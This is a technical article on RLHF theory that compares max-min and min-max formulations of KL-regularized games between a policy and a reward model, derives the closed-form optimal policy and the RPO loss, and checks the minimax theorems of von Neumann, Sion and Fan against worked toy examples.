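# Exchanging maximum and minimum in KL-regularized games between a policy and a reward model

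## The policy, the reward model and the two orders of optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its responses. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The scores are estimates from a finite number of judgements, so some are wrong, and training towards high scores tends to favour responses whose scores are too high.

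One remedy is to choose the language model whose lowest score, across all reward models consistent with the judgements, is highest. This maximum over language models of a minimum over reward models is hard to compute. Several methods instead compute a minimum over reward models of a maximum over language models, which is much easier. Swapping the order is valid only if the two problems have the same solution, which depends on properties that a set of neural-network reward models may lack.

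### Comparisons and the preference loss

The theory treats a language model as a policy π, a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of each response a to a prompt x. Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The data are N comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. In the offline setting, all the comparisons are collected before training starts, and no more can be added.

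The usual assumption about the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(x, a), and that people prefer response a¹ to response a⁰ with probability

P(a¹ over a⁰) = exp(r(x, a¹)) / [exp(r(x, a¹)) + exp(r(x, a⁰))] = σ(r(x, a¹) − r(x, a⁰)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

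Fitting a reward model means finding the r under which the observed labels are most probable, or equivalently the r with the smallest preference loss:

L(r) = −(1/N) · Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response's reward is lower by 1. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change it.

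### Why the fitted reward can be too high

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy case that has no prompt and three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b.

The loss on this dataset depends only on r(a) − r(b), so a reward model that scores a and b correctly but gives c a score of 5 has the same loss as the true reward. The score a network gives c depends on how it happens to generalize. A score that is too low does little harm, because training moves the policy away from c, but a score that is too high makes training move the policy toward c, the worst of the three responses.

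Real reward models have the same weakness on a larger scale. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that a fitted reward is close to the true reward only on responses typical of the policy that generated the data, and that the true reward cannot be reliably estimated elsewhere. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) says that policies consequently drift into unfamiliar responses that score highly but are no better in quality. This is usually called overoptimization or reward hacking.

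The standard brake is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Its measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|x) · log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)],

with the sum running over responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π ever produces a response that π_ref never does. In the toy case the policy "always a" has a divergence of log(1/0.45) = 0.80, and "always c", a bigger departure, has log(1/0.1) = 2.30. A weight β turns the divergence into a price in units of reward.

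The KL penalty does not always keep the policy from moving to c. Under the faulty reward model and with β = 1, "always c" scores 5 − 2.30 = 2.70, and "always a" scores 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A larger β would stop the move to c, but it would also hold back the move to a, because the penalty depends on the distance from π_ref, not on which responses the comparisons cover.

Still, in experiments with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the KL penalty than without it. When the reward model was deliberately made pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty. This suggests that the KL penalty and a pessimistic reward model partly substitute for each other.

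### Pessimism and the penalized objective

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes pessimism as using a deliberately low estimate of the reward where data are scarce. Suppose each option has a low estimate that never exceeds its true reward, and someone picks the option with the highest low estimate. The true reward of that pick is at least its own low estimate, which is at least the low estimate of the best option. The pick therefore falls short of the best option by no more than the error in the best option's low estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws the general lesson that the shortfall from relying on point estimates depends on the worst error on any option, while under pessimism it depends only on the uncertainty about the best option.

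This does not always hold. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* also constructs a class of rewards in which the lowest score that fits the data is zero for both of two competing responses, so pessimism cannot identify the good one. The argument requires the data to contain information about good responses.

A simple way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and take the lowest score. The methods at issue here go further and let an adversary choose from a whole reward class R, the set of reward functions under consideration. The quantity that the two sides fight over is the penalized objective,

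φ(π, r) = η · { E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) } + L(r),

where E_π[r] is the expected reward of responses from π, and E_base[r] is the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy π_base. Both expectations, and the KL term, also average over prompts. The policy side wants φ high and the reward side wants it low.

The reward model lowers E_π[r] by assigning low rewards to the policy's responses. Where comparisons contradict those rewards, L(r) rises and offsets some of the reduction; where there are no comparisons, the loss does not change. The preference loss thus serves the purpose of a constraint that the reward fit the data, such as the confidence set of reward parameters within which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the worst case. The weight η sets the relative importance of the value term in braces and the loss. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues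 (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, call the corresponding weight α. Because they sum the loss over comparisons instead of averaging it, their α equals N times η.

The objective includes a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Without it, the adversary could subtract 100 from every score, leaving the loss unchanged and lowering φ by 100η. If the scores were unbounded, the minimum would then be minus infinity for every policy, and the objective could not rank policies. Subtracting E_base[r] cancels any such shift. Other work removes the same freedom by fixing the zero point of the scores. Mei and colleagues admit only rewards whose average is zero under the baseline, which they call the "calibration policy", and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the average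 to zero under the policy that generated the data.

In the toy case, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, η = β = 1, and the baseline always chooses a, the preferred response in the data. For each policy, the adversary picks the reward that minimizes φ.

| Policy | True expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty, faulty reward model | φ under the worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.79 |
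| π_ref | 0.68 | 1.18 | −2.74 |
| always c | 0.00 | 2.70 | −7.30 |

Ranking the three policies by their worst case gives the correct order, which the faulty reward model exactly reverses. Against "always c", the adversary sets r(c) = 0 and r(a) = 5. It incurs almost no penalty for this, because a high score for a agrees with the only comparison.

Part of the credit belongs to the baseline, though. A policy that copies the baseline has the same expected reward as the baseline under every r, so the adversary cannot hurt it through the reward at all. Had the baseline been "always c", that policy would have come out at −2.30 and "always a" at −5.11. Liu and colleagues accordingly ask that the data cover the baseline, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses. (In the part of their paper that deals with the exchange they write π_ref in the baseline's place. Nothing in that argument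 turns on it, because the baseline term does not involve π.)

### Two problems, two games

The pessimistic choice of policy solves the max-min problem:

max over π of [ min over r in R of φ(π, r) ].

As a game, a developer commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows that policy picks the reward. The developer's best opening move is the policy whose worst case is least bad. The min-max problem has the same φ and the same two players, with the turns reversed:

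min over r in R of [ max over π of φ(π, r) ].

Now the adversary commits to a reward, and the developer answers with the best policy for it.

Moving second cannot hurt, since the second mover knows more and has all the same options. University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412*, a lecture on game theory, gives this as the reason why the min-max value is never below the max-min value. University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems*, a set of course notes, stresses that the inequality holds for any function whatever. The proof takes three lines:

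1. For any policy π′ and any reward r′, min over r of φ(π′, r) ≤ φ(π′, r′) ≤ max over π of φ(π, r′).
2. The left end does not depend on r′ and the right end does not depend on π′, so the inequality between the two ends survives any choice of either.
3. Choose π′ to make the left end as large as possible and r′ to make the right end as small as possible: max-min ≤ min-max.

The duality gap δ is the min-max value minus the max-min value. It is never negative, and the exchange preserves the value exactly when δ = 0.

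A gap is easy to produce. Let there be two responses, a and b, and two rewards in the class. Reward r₁ gives a a score of 1 and b a score of −1, and r₂ does the opposite. The data contain no comparison of a with b, so both rewards fit equally well, and the baseline tosses a fair coin between a and b, so its expected reward is zero under either. Leaving out the KL penalty and setting η = 1, the value term is:

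| | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | −1 |
| always b | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the developer must pick a single row and the adversary a single column. If the developer goes first, the adversary picks the column with the −1 in that row, so the max-min value is −1. If the adversary goes first, the developer picks the row with the 1 in that column, so the min-max value is 1, a gap of 2. This game is Matching Pennies, and *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives the same two values for it when players may not randomize.

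A language model can randomize. A policy that gives responses a and b with equal probability has an expected reward of 0 under both r₁ and r₂, which raises the max-min value from −1 to 0. The min-max value stays at 1, because once the adversary has committed to r₁ or r₂, the developer can still collect 1 by always giving the favoured response. Half the gap remains because the reward class contains nothing between r₁ and r₂. Adding the average of r₁ and r₂, which scores both responses 0, closes the gap because the adversary can then hold the developer to 0 even when moving first. Minimax theorems generalize this observation into conditions under which δ must be zero.

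### What the exchange is for

Liu and colleagues prove the pessimistic guarantee for the max-min problem: its solution comes close, in true reward, to any policy that the comparisons cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks as the data grow. But solving the problem directly is laborious. The worst-case reward changes whenever the policy does, so a developer would have to refit an adversarial reward model repeatedly while training the language model.

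In the min-max problem, the reward is fixed when the policy is chosen. The inner problem is therefore the ordinary RLHF task of maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty, and its known solution is the reference policy with each probability reweighted by exp(r/β). Substituting this solution leaves a single minimization over rewards. Liu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both take this approach, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) makes the same exchange of maximum and minimum for a different objective, under regularity conditions on its reward class.

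A developer who exchanges the maximum and minimum when the gap is positive can lose the protection that motivated the max-min problem. In the game with only r₁ and r₂, both rewards solve the min-max problem. If the computation returns r₁, the best policy for it is "always a", which scores −1 if r₂ is the true reward. The coin-tossing policy, which solves the max-min problem, scores 0 under both rewards.

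## The closed-form policy and the loss it leads to

The inner step of the min-max problem, finding the best policy for a fixed reward, has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a reward r, the quantity to maximize over policies is

J(π, r) = Σ π(a|x) · r(x, a) − β · Σ π(a|x) · log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)].

### Completing the KL divergence

The solution comes from rewriting J as a constant minus a single KL divergence, much as completing the square turns a quadratic into a constant minus a square.

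1. Write the reward as a logarithm, r(x, a) = β · log exp(r(x, a)/β), and merge the two sums: J(π, r) = −β · Σ π(a|x) · log[π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β))].
2. The denominator in the logarithm is not a policy, because over all responses it adds up to Z_r(x) = Σ π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) instead of 1. Dividing by this normalizing factor gives a policy: π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z_r(x).
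3. Replace the denominator by Z_r(x) · π_r(a|x). Since the probabilities π(a|x) add up to 1, the factor Z_r(x) comes out of the sum: J(π, r) = β · log Z_r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the KL term contains π, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r, the KL-optimal policy, is the only maximizer, and the maximum is β · log Z_r(x). With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately, and the maximum is the average of β · log Z_r(x) over prompts. The formula is older than its use in preference training. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023).

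The rewritten objective also shows that any other policy π scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r) below the maximum. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and base their error bounds on it. The result holds in the toy case with three responses. Under the faulty reward (1, 0.5 and 5 for a, b and c) and with β = 1, Z_r is 16.8, the KL-optimal policy gives c a probability of 88%, and the maximum is 2.82. The policy "always c" scored 2.70, and the 0.12 shortfall is its KL divergence from π_r. Under the true reward, the KL-optimal policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 59%, 36% and 5%.

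The policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response when β is small and stays near the reference when β is large. With the true rewards, the probability of a is 99% at β = 0.1 and 46% at β = 10, compared with 45% under π_ref. Xiong and colleagues consider the randomness of π_r an advantage. They argue that a policy that only maximized a reward for safety would tend to avoid answering.

### The maximum is convex in the reward

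For a fixed policy, J is a linear function of the reward plus a constant. The quantity β · log Z_r is the maximum of J over all policies, and a maximum of such functions is always convex. Its value at the average of two rewards is therefore never above the average of its values at those rewards.

In the earlier game, for example, r₁ scores a as 1 and b as −1, and r₂ scores a as −1 and b as 1. If π_ref gives each response probability 1/2 and β = 1, then log Z is 0.43 under either reward. Under the average of the two rewards, which scores both responses 0, log Z is 0.

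The other two parts of the min-max objective are the baseline term, which is linear in r, and the preference loss, which is convex. The whole problem is therefore a convex minimization over rewards if the reward class contains all averages of its members.

### From the min-max problem to a loss on the policy

Liu and colleagues turn this minimization over rewards into a loss on the language model. Let a⁰ be a response drawn from the baseline policy.

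1. Put in the solution of the inner problem. What remains is to minimize η · E[β · log Z_r(x) − r(x, a⁰)] + L(r) over rewards.
2. Take the logarithm of the formula for π_r and solve for the reward: r(x, a) = β · log[π_r(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + β · log Z_r(x).
3. Substitute this for r(x, a⁰) in the value term. The two copies of β · log Z_r(x) have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves −β · log[π_r(a⁰|x) / π_ref(a⁰|x)].
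4. Substitute it in the preference loss as well. The loss contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, and both have the same Z_r(x), so the factor cancels again.
5. Drop the term ηβ · E[log π_ref(a⁰|x)], which does not depend on r.

The method is practical only because Z_r(x) cancels. Z_r(x) is a sum over every possible response, and *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) notes that it is generally hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 100-token responses alone would contribute about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms.

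Liu and colleagues equate the expressions before and after step 5, although they differ by a constant. The constant doesn't change the minimizer, but anyone who needs the min-max value, for instance to compute the duality gap, has to add it back.

After step 5 the reward appears only through its KL-optimal policy. Liu and colleagues therefore replace π_r by the language model π_θ, with parameters θ, and minimize

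ηβ · E[−log π_θ(a⁰|x)] + L(β · log(π_θ/π_ref))

directly over θ. They call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The right-hand term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Written out, it is

−(1/N) · Σ log σ(β · log[π_θ(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − β · log[π_θ(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)]).

Direct preference optimization uses β · log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. The left-hand term is the negative log-likelihood of baseline responses, the usual loss for training a model to imitate examples.

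When η = 0, the value term disappears and only the DPO loss remains. The reward is then learned from the data alone and determines the policy, so there is no need to exchange the maximum and minimum.

Replacing π_r by π_θ assumes that the network's policies correspond to the rewards in the class. In the toy case with rewards between 0 and 5, η = β = 1 and "always a" as the baseline, the min-max problem has the solution r = (5, 0, 0). The KL-optimal policy for this reward assigns probability 99.2% to a, and the bound on rewards prevents a higher value. Without that bound, the policy that minimizes the RPO loss assigns probability 100% to a, the solution Liu and colleagues report for this example. The difference is tiny here, but it means the loss on θ can have a different solution from the problem on r.

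### What the likelihood term changes

The same example shows why DPO alone is not enough. Since π_ref gives a and b equal probabilities, the DPO loss for "a beat b" is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). This loss is zero whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c has the same DPO loss as "always a". With a as the baseline response, the likelihood term adds 0.69 · ηβ to the loss of the even split and nothing to that of "always a".

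Liu and colleagues explain the effect on training through the gradient. For one comparison, the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

β · w · [∇log π_θ(preferred|x) − ∇log π_θ(rejected|x)],

where w = σ(−d), and d is the preferred response's lead in implied reward β · log(π_θ/π_ref). The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The likelihood term adds a push of ηβ · ∇log π_θ(a⁰|x) towards the baseline response. In their account β only rescales the step for a comparison, while η changes its direction. That is right for a single comparison. Over a whole batch β also affects direction, since w depends on β and determines how much each comparison counts.

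If the baseline responses are the preferred ones, the DPO term pushes towards a preferred response with strength βw, and the likelihood term with strength βη. Training starts at π_ref, where w = 0.5. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their experiments, so the likelihood term starts at 1% of the strength of the DPO term. As the model learns a comparison, w falls, and the two terms are equally strong at a lead of 5.3. The likelihood term therefore has most influence on comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin, because the DPO term is very weak there.

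### The same loss from a calibrated reward class

Mei and colleagues reach the same loss from a different starting point. They begin with reward fitting and add a charge for rewards that promise a high value:

minimize L(r) + η · J*(r), where J*(r) = max over π of J(π, r), averaged over prompts.

This is already a min-max problem. It has no baseline term because its reward class contains only rewards whose average under the calibration policy π_cal is zero.

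That condition does the work of Liu and colleagues' first cancellation. By step 2 above, r(x, a) − β · log[π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] equals β · log Z_r(x) for every response a. An average over responses is therefore the same whichever policy supplies them, and Mei and colleagues take the average under π_cal. The reward then averages to zero by assumption, and the rest is

J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r/π_ref)].

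Two intermediate lines of the paper's derivation lack a factor β, but the final line is correct. In the toy case with "always a" as the calibration policy, the reward (5, 0, 0) becomes (0, −5, −5), and both sides of the equation then equal −0.79.

Substituting into the preference loss gives DPO plus ηβ times the negative log-likelihood of calibration responses, again up to a constant. The two derivations agree whenever the baseline and calibration policies are the same. Mei and colleagues then drop the restriction on rewards, arguing that every policy is KL-optimal for some reward in their class. Scores in that class have no upper or lower bound, so the difference between 99.2% and 100% does not arise.

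They also replace the constant log π_ref with log π_cal, which turns the added term into ηβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π). Unlike the original penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), this term becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the calibration policy can produce. Several earlier methods added similar terms to preference losses. Mei and colleagues mention DPO-Positive, whose designers saw DPO make preferred answers less likely and added a term to prevent it.

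The formula also holds, and the loss keeps its form, when each token of a response is treated as a separate action. In Mei and colleagues' derivation for this case, the value of the starting prompt replaces β · log Z_r(x), and log π(a|x) becomes a sum over tokens.

### Why the max-min order has no such shortcut

With the policy fixed, the inner step of the max-min problem is to

minimize η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r]) + L(r) over rewards.

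The KL penalty does not involve r, so it is now a constant, and the method that produced π_r does not help. If π equals the baseline, the value term is zero and the inner problem reduces to fitting a reward model to the preference loss, which already requires numerical optimization. For any other policy, the objective also includes a term linear in r.

The worst-case reward depends on the policy, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and one comparison, in which a beat b. The baseline chooses each response with probability ½. If the policy chooses a with probability p, and d = r(a) − r(b), the adversary minimizes η · (p − ½) · d + log(1 + exp(−d)). For p above ½ and η = 1, setting the derivative to zero gives σ(−d) = p − ½. The worst-case reward puts a ahead by 2.20 when p = 0.6 but by only 0.41 when p = 0.9. As p increases, shrinking a's lead reduces the first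 term by more, so the adversary accepts a worse fit to the data.

With real data, each response can appear in several comparisons, and a network makes the scores of different responses depend on each other, so the single equation becomes a large system of coupled nonlinear equations.

The standard form of pessimism takes the worst reward within a confidence set, which contains every reward whose loss is within a fixed amount of the smallest possible loss. Mei and colleagues show that the penalized version is equivalent to using such a set with an amount that depends on the policy. In the example, the smallest possible loss is zero, and the worst reward has a loss of 0.11 at p = 0.6 and 0.51 at p = 0.9. The penalized version is thus still a form of pessimism, but it allows the worst reward to fit the data less well when the policy departs further from the baseline.

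### Optimism needs no exchange

In the online setting, developers can collect new comparisons during training, so overestimating a response's reward does less lasting damage. The policy generates the response, people judge it, and the next fit of the reward model corrects the score. Optimism, meaning favouring reward models that predict a high value, is therefore useful because it leads the policy to try responses whose quality is still unknown.

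Mei and colleagues implement this by changing one sign. In each round they sample a prompt, draw two answers from the current policy, ask which is better, and add the result to the data. They then minimize L(r) − η · J*(r). Since minus a maximum is the minimum of the negative, this equals

min over r of [ min over π of { L(r) − η · J(π, r) } ].

The order of two minimizations can always be swapped, because either order finds the smallest value over all pairs of a policy and a reward. In the 2-by-2 table for r₁ and r₂, the smallest entry is −1 whether one searches by rows or by columns. This requires no convexity or compactness, and the policy and reward found in either order attain the smallest value.

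The same substitution works here, but the likelihood term has the opposite sign. The loss is now the DPO loss minus ηβ times the negative log-likelihood of calibration responses, so training pushes the policy away from the calibration policy instead of towards it.

The two minimizations can be done in either order, but the problem is still not easy. J* is convex in the reward, so subtracting it from the convex preference loss can leave a nonconvex function with several local minima. The function may also have no minimum. If the calibration policy is "always c" and the only comparison is between a and b, the loss falls without limit as the probability of c goes to zero. Mei and colleagues prevent this in their analysis by assuming that the reward parameters stay within a fixed bound.

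### Fixing a pessimistic reward in advance

A developer can also be pessimistic without an adversary. Xiong and colleagues fit an ordinary reward model r̂ and subtract an estimate Γ(x, a) of how uncertain each score is. The result, r̂ − Γ, is a single fixed reward. Choosing the policy is then a plain maximization, and the KL-optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r̂ − Γ)/β). (Xiong and colleagues write η for the weight of the KL penalty.)

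Their Proposition 1 turns this into a direct loss by the same substitution. Solving for the fitted reward gives r̂ = Γ + β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z, and Z cancels in the preference loss. What remains is the DPO loss with an additional margin inside σ for each comparison:

Γ(x, preferred) − Γ(x, rejected).

The formula printed in the proposition lacks the minus sign that makes it a loss. The proof maximizes the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing the loss with the minus sign included. If the data support a lead of 2 for the preferred response, but the uncertainty in its score is 1 higher than in the other's, the margin accounts for 1 of the 2 and the policy only has to express the remaining 1.

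Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that penalizes the uncertainty of the policy as a whole. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. The penalty grows with the distance between the policy's average features and those of a reference point, with more weight on directions about which the comparisons provide little information. It equals the most that an adversary could lower the policy's average reward, relative to the reference point, by choosing weights within an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. The inner minimum of this max-min problem therefore has a closed form, because the reward is linear and the set is an ellipsoid. But the penalty is not an average of separate penalties on responses, so it cannot serve as Γ in r̂ − Γ, and the formula for π_r no longer gives the best policy.

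The coin-tossing game shows what the simpler, response-by-response penalty misses. If a has the feature +1 and b has the feature −1, with the reference point at 0, each response on its own is equally uncertain, so subtracting Γ lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged. The features average to 0 over a fair coin toss, so the penalty on the whole policy disappears. Only the whole-policy penalty rewards the developer for hedging. Xiong and colleagues accordingly prove a tighter bound for it, but point out that the response-by-response penalty is far easier to use with existing training methods.

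The response-by-response approach still needs a usable Γ, which has a formula when rewards are linear. For neural networks, Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation an open problem and use heuristics, such as training five reward models and subtracting a multiple of the variance of their rewards from the mean.

The direct loss also has the weakness that it includes Γ only for responses that occur in a comparison. In the toy case, if a developer computes r̂ − Γ explicitly and Γ(c) is 5, the faulty score of 5 for c drops to 0, and the KL-optimal policy gives c a probability of 5% instead of 88%. But the data compare only a with b, so Γ(c) never enters the direct loss, which leaves the probability of c as undetermined as DPO does. Xiong and colleagues similarly note that the policy minimizing the plain DPO loss can be arbitrary where the data contain no responses of a certain kind. A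 policy class with few parameters can still tie c to a and b through shared features, but a flexible one need not. The likelihood term in RPO makes baseline responses more likely, which takes probability from all other responses, including those that no one has compared.

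## Convexity conditions for exchanging maximum and minimum

The closed-form policy and the RPO loss come from the min-max problem, while the pessimistic guarantee applies to the max-min problem. Whether the two problems have the same value depends mostly on the reward class.

### One objective, two reward classes

Take two responses, a and b, a reference policy that gives each probability ½, and η = β = 1. Leave out the preference loss and the baseline. If the policy gives a probability p, then

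φ = p · r(a) + (1 − p) · r(b) − KL,

where the KL penalty is 0 at p = ½ and rises to log 2 = 0.69 at p = 0 and p = 1.

Suppose the class contains every reward (t, 1 − t) with t from 0 to 1, where the first number is the score of a. If the developer moves first, the adversary gives the likelier response a score of 0. The developer's worst-case value is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus the KL penalty. This value is highest at p = ½, where it equals 0.5. If the adversary moves first, the developer's best policy has value log[(e^t + e^(1−t))/2], which is lowest at t = ½, where it also equals 0.5.

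If the reward set is reduced to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the max-min value stays at 0.5, because one of these two extremes is always optimal for an adversary who moves second. The min-max value rises to log[(e + 1)/2] = 0.620, because an adversary who moves first can no longer choose (½, ½), which was its best option.

| Reward class | Max-min value | Min-max value | Gap | Worst case of the min-max policy |
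|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (t, 1 − t) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| only (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.120 | 0.158 |

The last column shows how much the developer loses in the worst case by exchanging maximum and minimum. With two rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both solve the min-max problem. If the computation returns (1, 0), the min-max policy chooses the option with reward 1 with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Under (0, 1), that policy earns 0.269 and has a KL penalty of 0.111, so it scores 0.158. The coin toss scores 0.5 under either reward, so the developer loses 0.342 in the worst case, almost three times the duality gap.

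The formula for φ is the same in both rows, and it is linear in the reward. Only the set of available rewards differs.

### The theorems of von Neumann, Sion and Fan

In the usual notation of minimax theorems, one player chooses x from a set X to maximize f(x, y), and the other chooses y from a set Y to minimize it. Here x is the policy, y is the reward, and f is the penalized objective.

John von Neumann proved the original theorem in 1928. As Repovš and Semenov (2006) state it, the two values agree if

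- X and Y are finite-dimensional simplices, and
- f is bilinear.

A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of options. A bilinear function is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, as expected payoffs are when both players randomize. The expected reward is bilinear if the adversary chooses weights on a finite list of reward models. The full φ is not bilinear, because the KL penalty is curved in the policy and the preference loss is curved in the reward.

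Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, works with a much weaker condition than linearity. He calls f quasi-convex in y if, for every x and every number c, the set of y with f(x, y) ≤ c is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its members. Quasi-concave in x is the same condition on the sets where f(x, y) ≥ c. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem*, lists the hypotheses of Sion's theorem:

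- Y is a convex and compact subset of a topological vector space, which is a space with weighted averages and limits.
- X is a convex subset of such a space, and need not be compact.
- For every x, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y. Lower semicontinuous means that the value at a point may be suddenly lower than the values around it, but not suddenly higher.
- For every y, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x, the mirror image.

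Delatte also assumes that all spaces are Hausdorff, so any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. By the theorem, the minimum over y of the supremum over x then equals the supremum over x of the minimum over y. The supremum is the smallest number that no value exceeds, and it replaces the maximum because a best x may not exist. Von Neumann's 1928 paper contained a similar result for continuous functions on simplices, although most later authors cite only the bilinear case.

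Ky Fan's *Minimax Theorems* (1953) relaxes the sets instead. Liu and colleagues restate his theorem as their Lemma C.2, with these hypotheses:

- X is any nonempty set, with or without a notion of limit.
- Y is a nonempty compact topological space.
- f is lower semicontinuous in y.
- f is concave-like in x: for any x₁, x₂ and any weight α between 0 and 1, some x₃ in X satisfies f(x₃, y) ≥ α · f(x₁, y) + (1 − α) · f(x₂, y) for every y at once.
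- f is convex-like in y: for any y₁, y₂ and α, some y₃ in Y satisfies f(x, y₃) ≤ α · f(x, y₁) + (1 − α) · f(x, y₂) for every x at once.

These conditions average payoffs and never average x₁ with x₂ or y₁ with y₂, so they make sense even for sets in which averages do not exist. (The lemma has a maximum over X where its hypotheses guarantee only a supremum. With finitely many prompts and responses this makes no difference, because some policy attains the max-min value.)

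Sion's theorem and Fan's each cover cases that the other does not. Suppose the payoff is the square root of the expected reward, with no KL penalty and with all rewards (t, 1 − t). Sion's theorem applies because an increasing function of a linear one is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave, and the max-min and min-max values are both √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Fan's theorem does not apply, because the payoff is not convex-like. Some reward would need a payoff no higher than the average payoff under (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is ½ for both "always a" and "always b". The two policies require t ≤ ¼ and t ≥ ¾ respectively, so no reward works for both. Now suppose the only rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Sion's theorem does not apply because they do not form a convex set. Fan's does apply for the objective of the first example, because the developer's payoff under (0, 0) is no higher than any average of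 the payoffs under the other rewards.

Fan's relaxation is the useful one for preference training. Because φ is already convex in the reward, weakening that condition to quasi-convexity gains nothing. The assumption that the reward class is a convex set is more doubtful.

### How the conditions close the gap

Each of Fan's conditions has one role in the proof. The proof shows that for any number v below the min-max value, some policy scores at least v under every reward. The max-min value is therefore at least v, and since v can be arbitrarily close to the min-max value, the gap between the two values is zero.

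1. For every reward r, some policy scores above v, because v is below the min-max value. By lower semicontinuity, that policy also scores above v under all rewards close to r. Because R is compact, a finite number of policies π₁, …, πₙ then suffices for every reward to have at least one of them above v.
2. For each reward, plot the point (φ(π₁, r), …, φ(πₙ, r)). Shade every point that is at least as high in all coordinates as some plotted point. Because φ is convex-like, the shaded region is convex.
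3. The point (v, …, v) lies outside the region, since every plotted point has a coordinate above v.
4. A flat surface can separate a convex region from a point outside it. So there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, for which Σ wᵢ · φ(πᵢ, r) ≥ v under every reward.
5. Because φ is concave-like, a single policy scores at least this weighted sum under every reward, and therefore at least v.

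If the reward class contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), step 2 fails. Let v = 0.6, and let π₁ and π₂ be the KL-optimal policies for the two rewards. The plotted points are (0.620, 0.158) and (0.158, 0.620). Each has a coordinate above 0.6, but the shaded region consists of two separate corners, so it is not convex. For any choice of weights, at least one of the points has a weighted sum of at most 0.389, so step 4 cannot be applied. If the class also contains (½, ½), the plot gains the point (0.389, 0.389), and neither policy reaches 0.6 under this reward. This is expected, because the min-max value is now 0.5.

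### Checking the penalized objective

The conditions hold on the policy side. Liu and colleagues allow every policy that gives positive probability only to responses that π_ref can produce. Any weighted average of two such policies is also in the set, so the set is convex. (The set of policies that a fixed network architecture can represent may not be.) The expected reward is linear in π and the KL divergence is convex in π, so subtracting the divergence from the reward gives a concave function. In the two-response example, "always a" and "always b" each have a KL penalty of 0.69, while their average, the coin toss, has a penalty of zero. Because of concavity, the developer's objective at an average of two policies is at least the average of its values at those policies, so the averaged policy can serve as x₃ in Fan's condition.

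Fan's theorem applies to real-valued functions, but Liu and colleagues permit infinitely many responses, so the KL divergence can be infinite even when π produces only responses that π_ref could also produce. If rewards are bounded, one can discard the policies with infinite divergence, because none of them could be optimal and the remaining policies still form a convex set.

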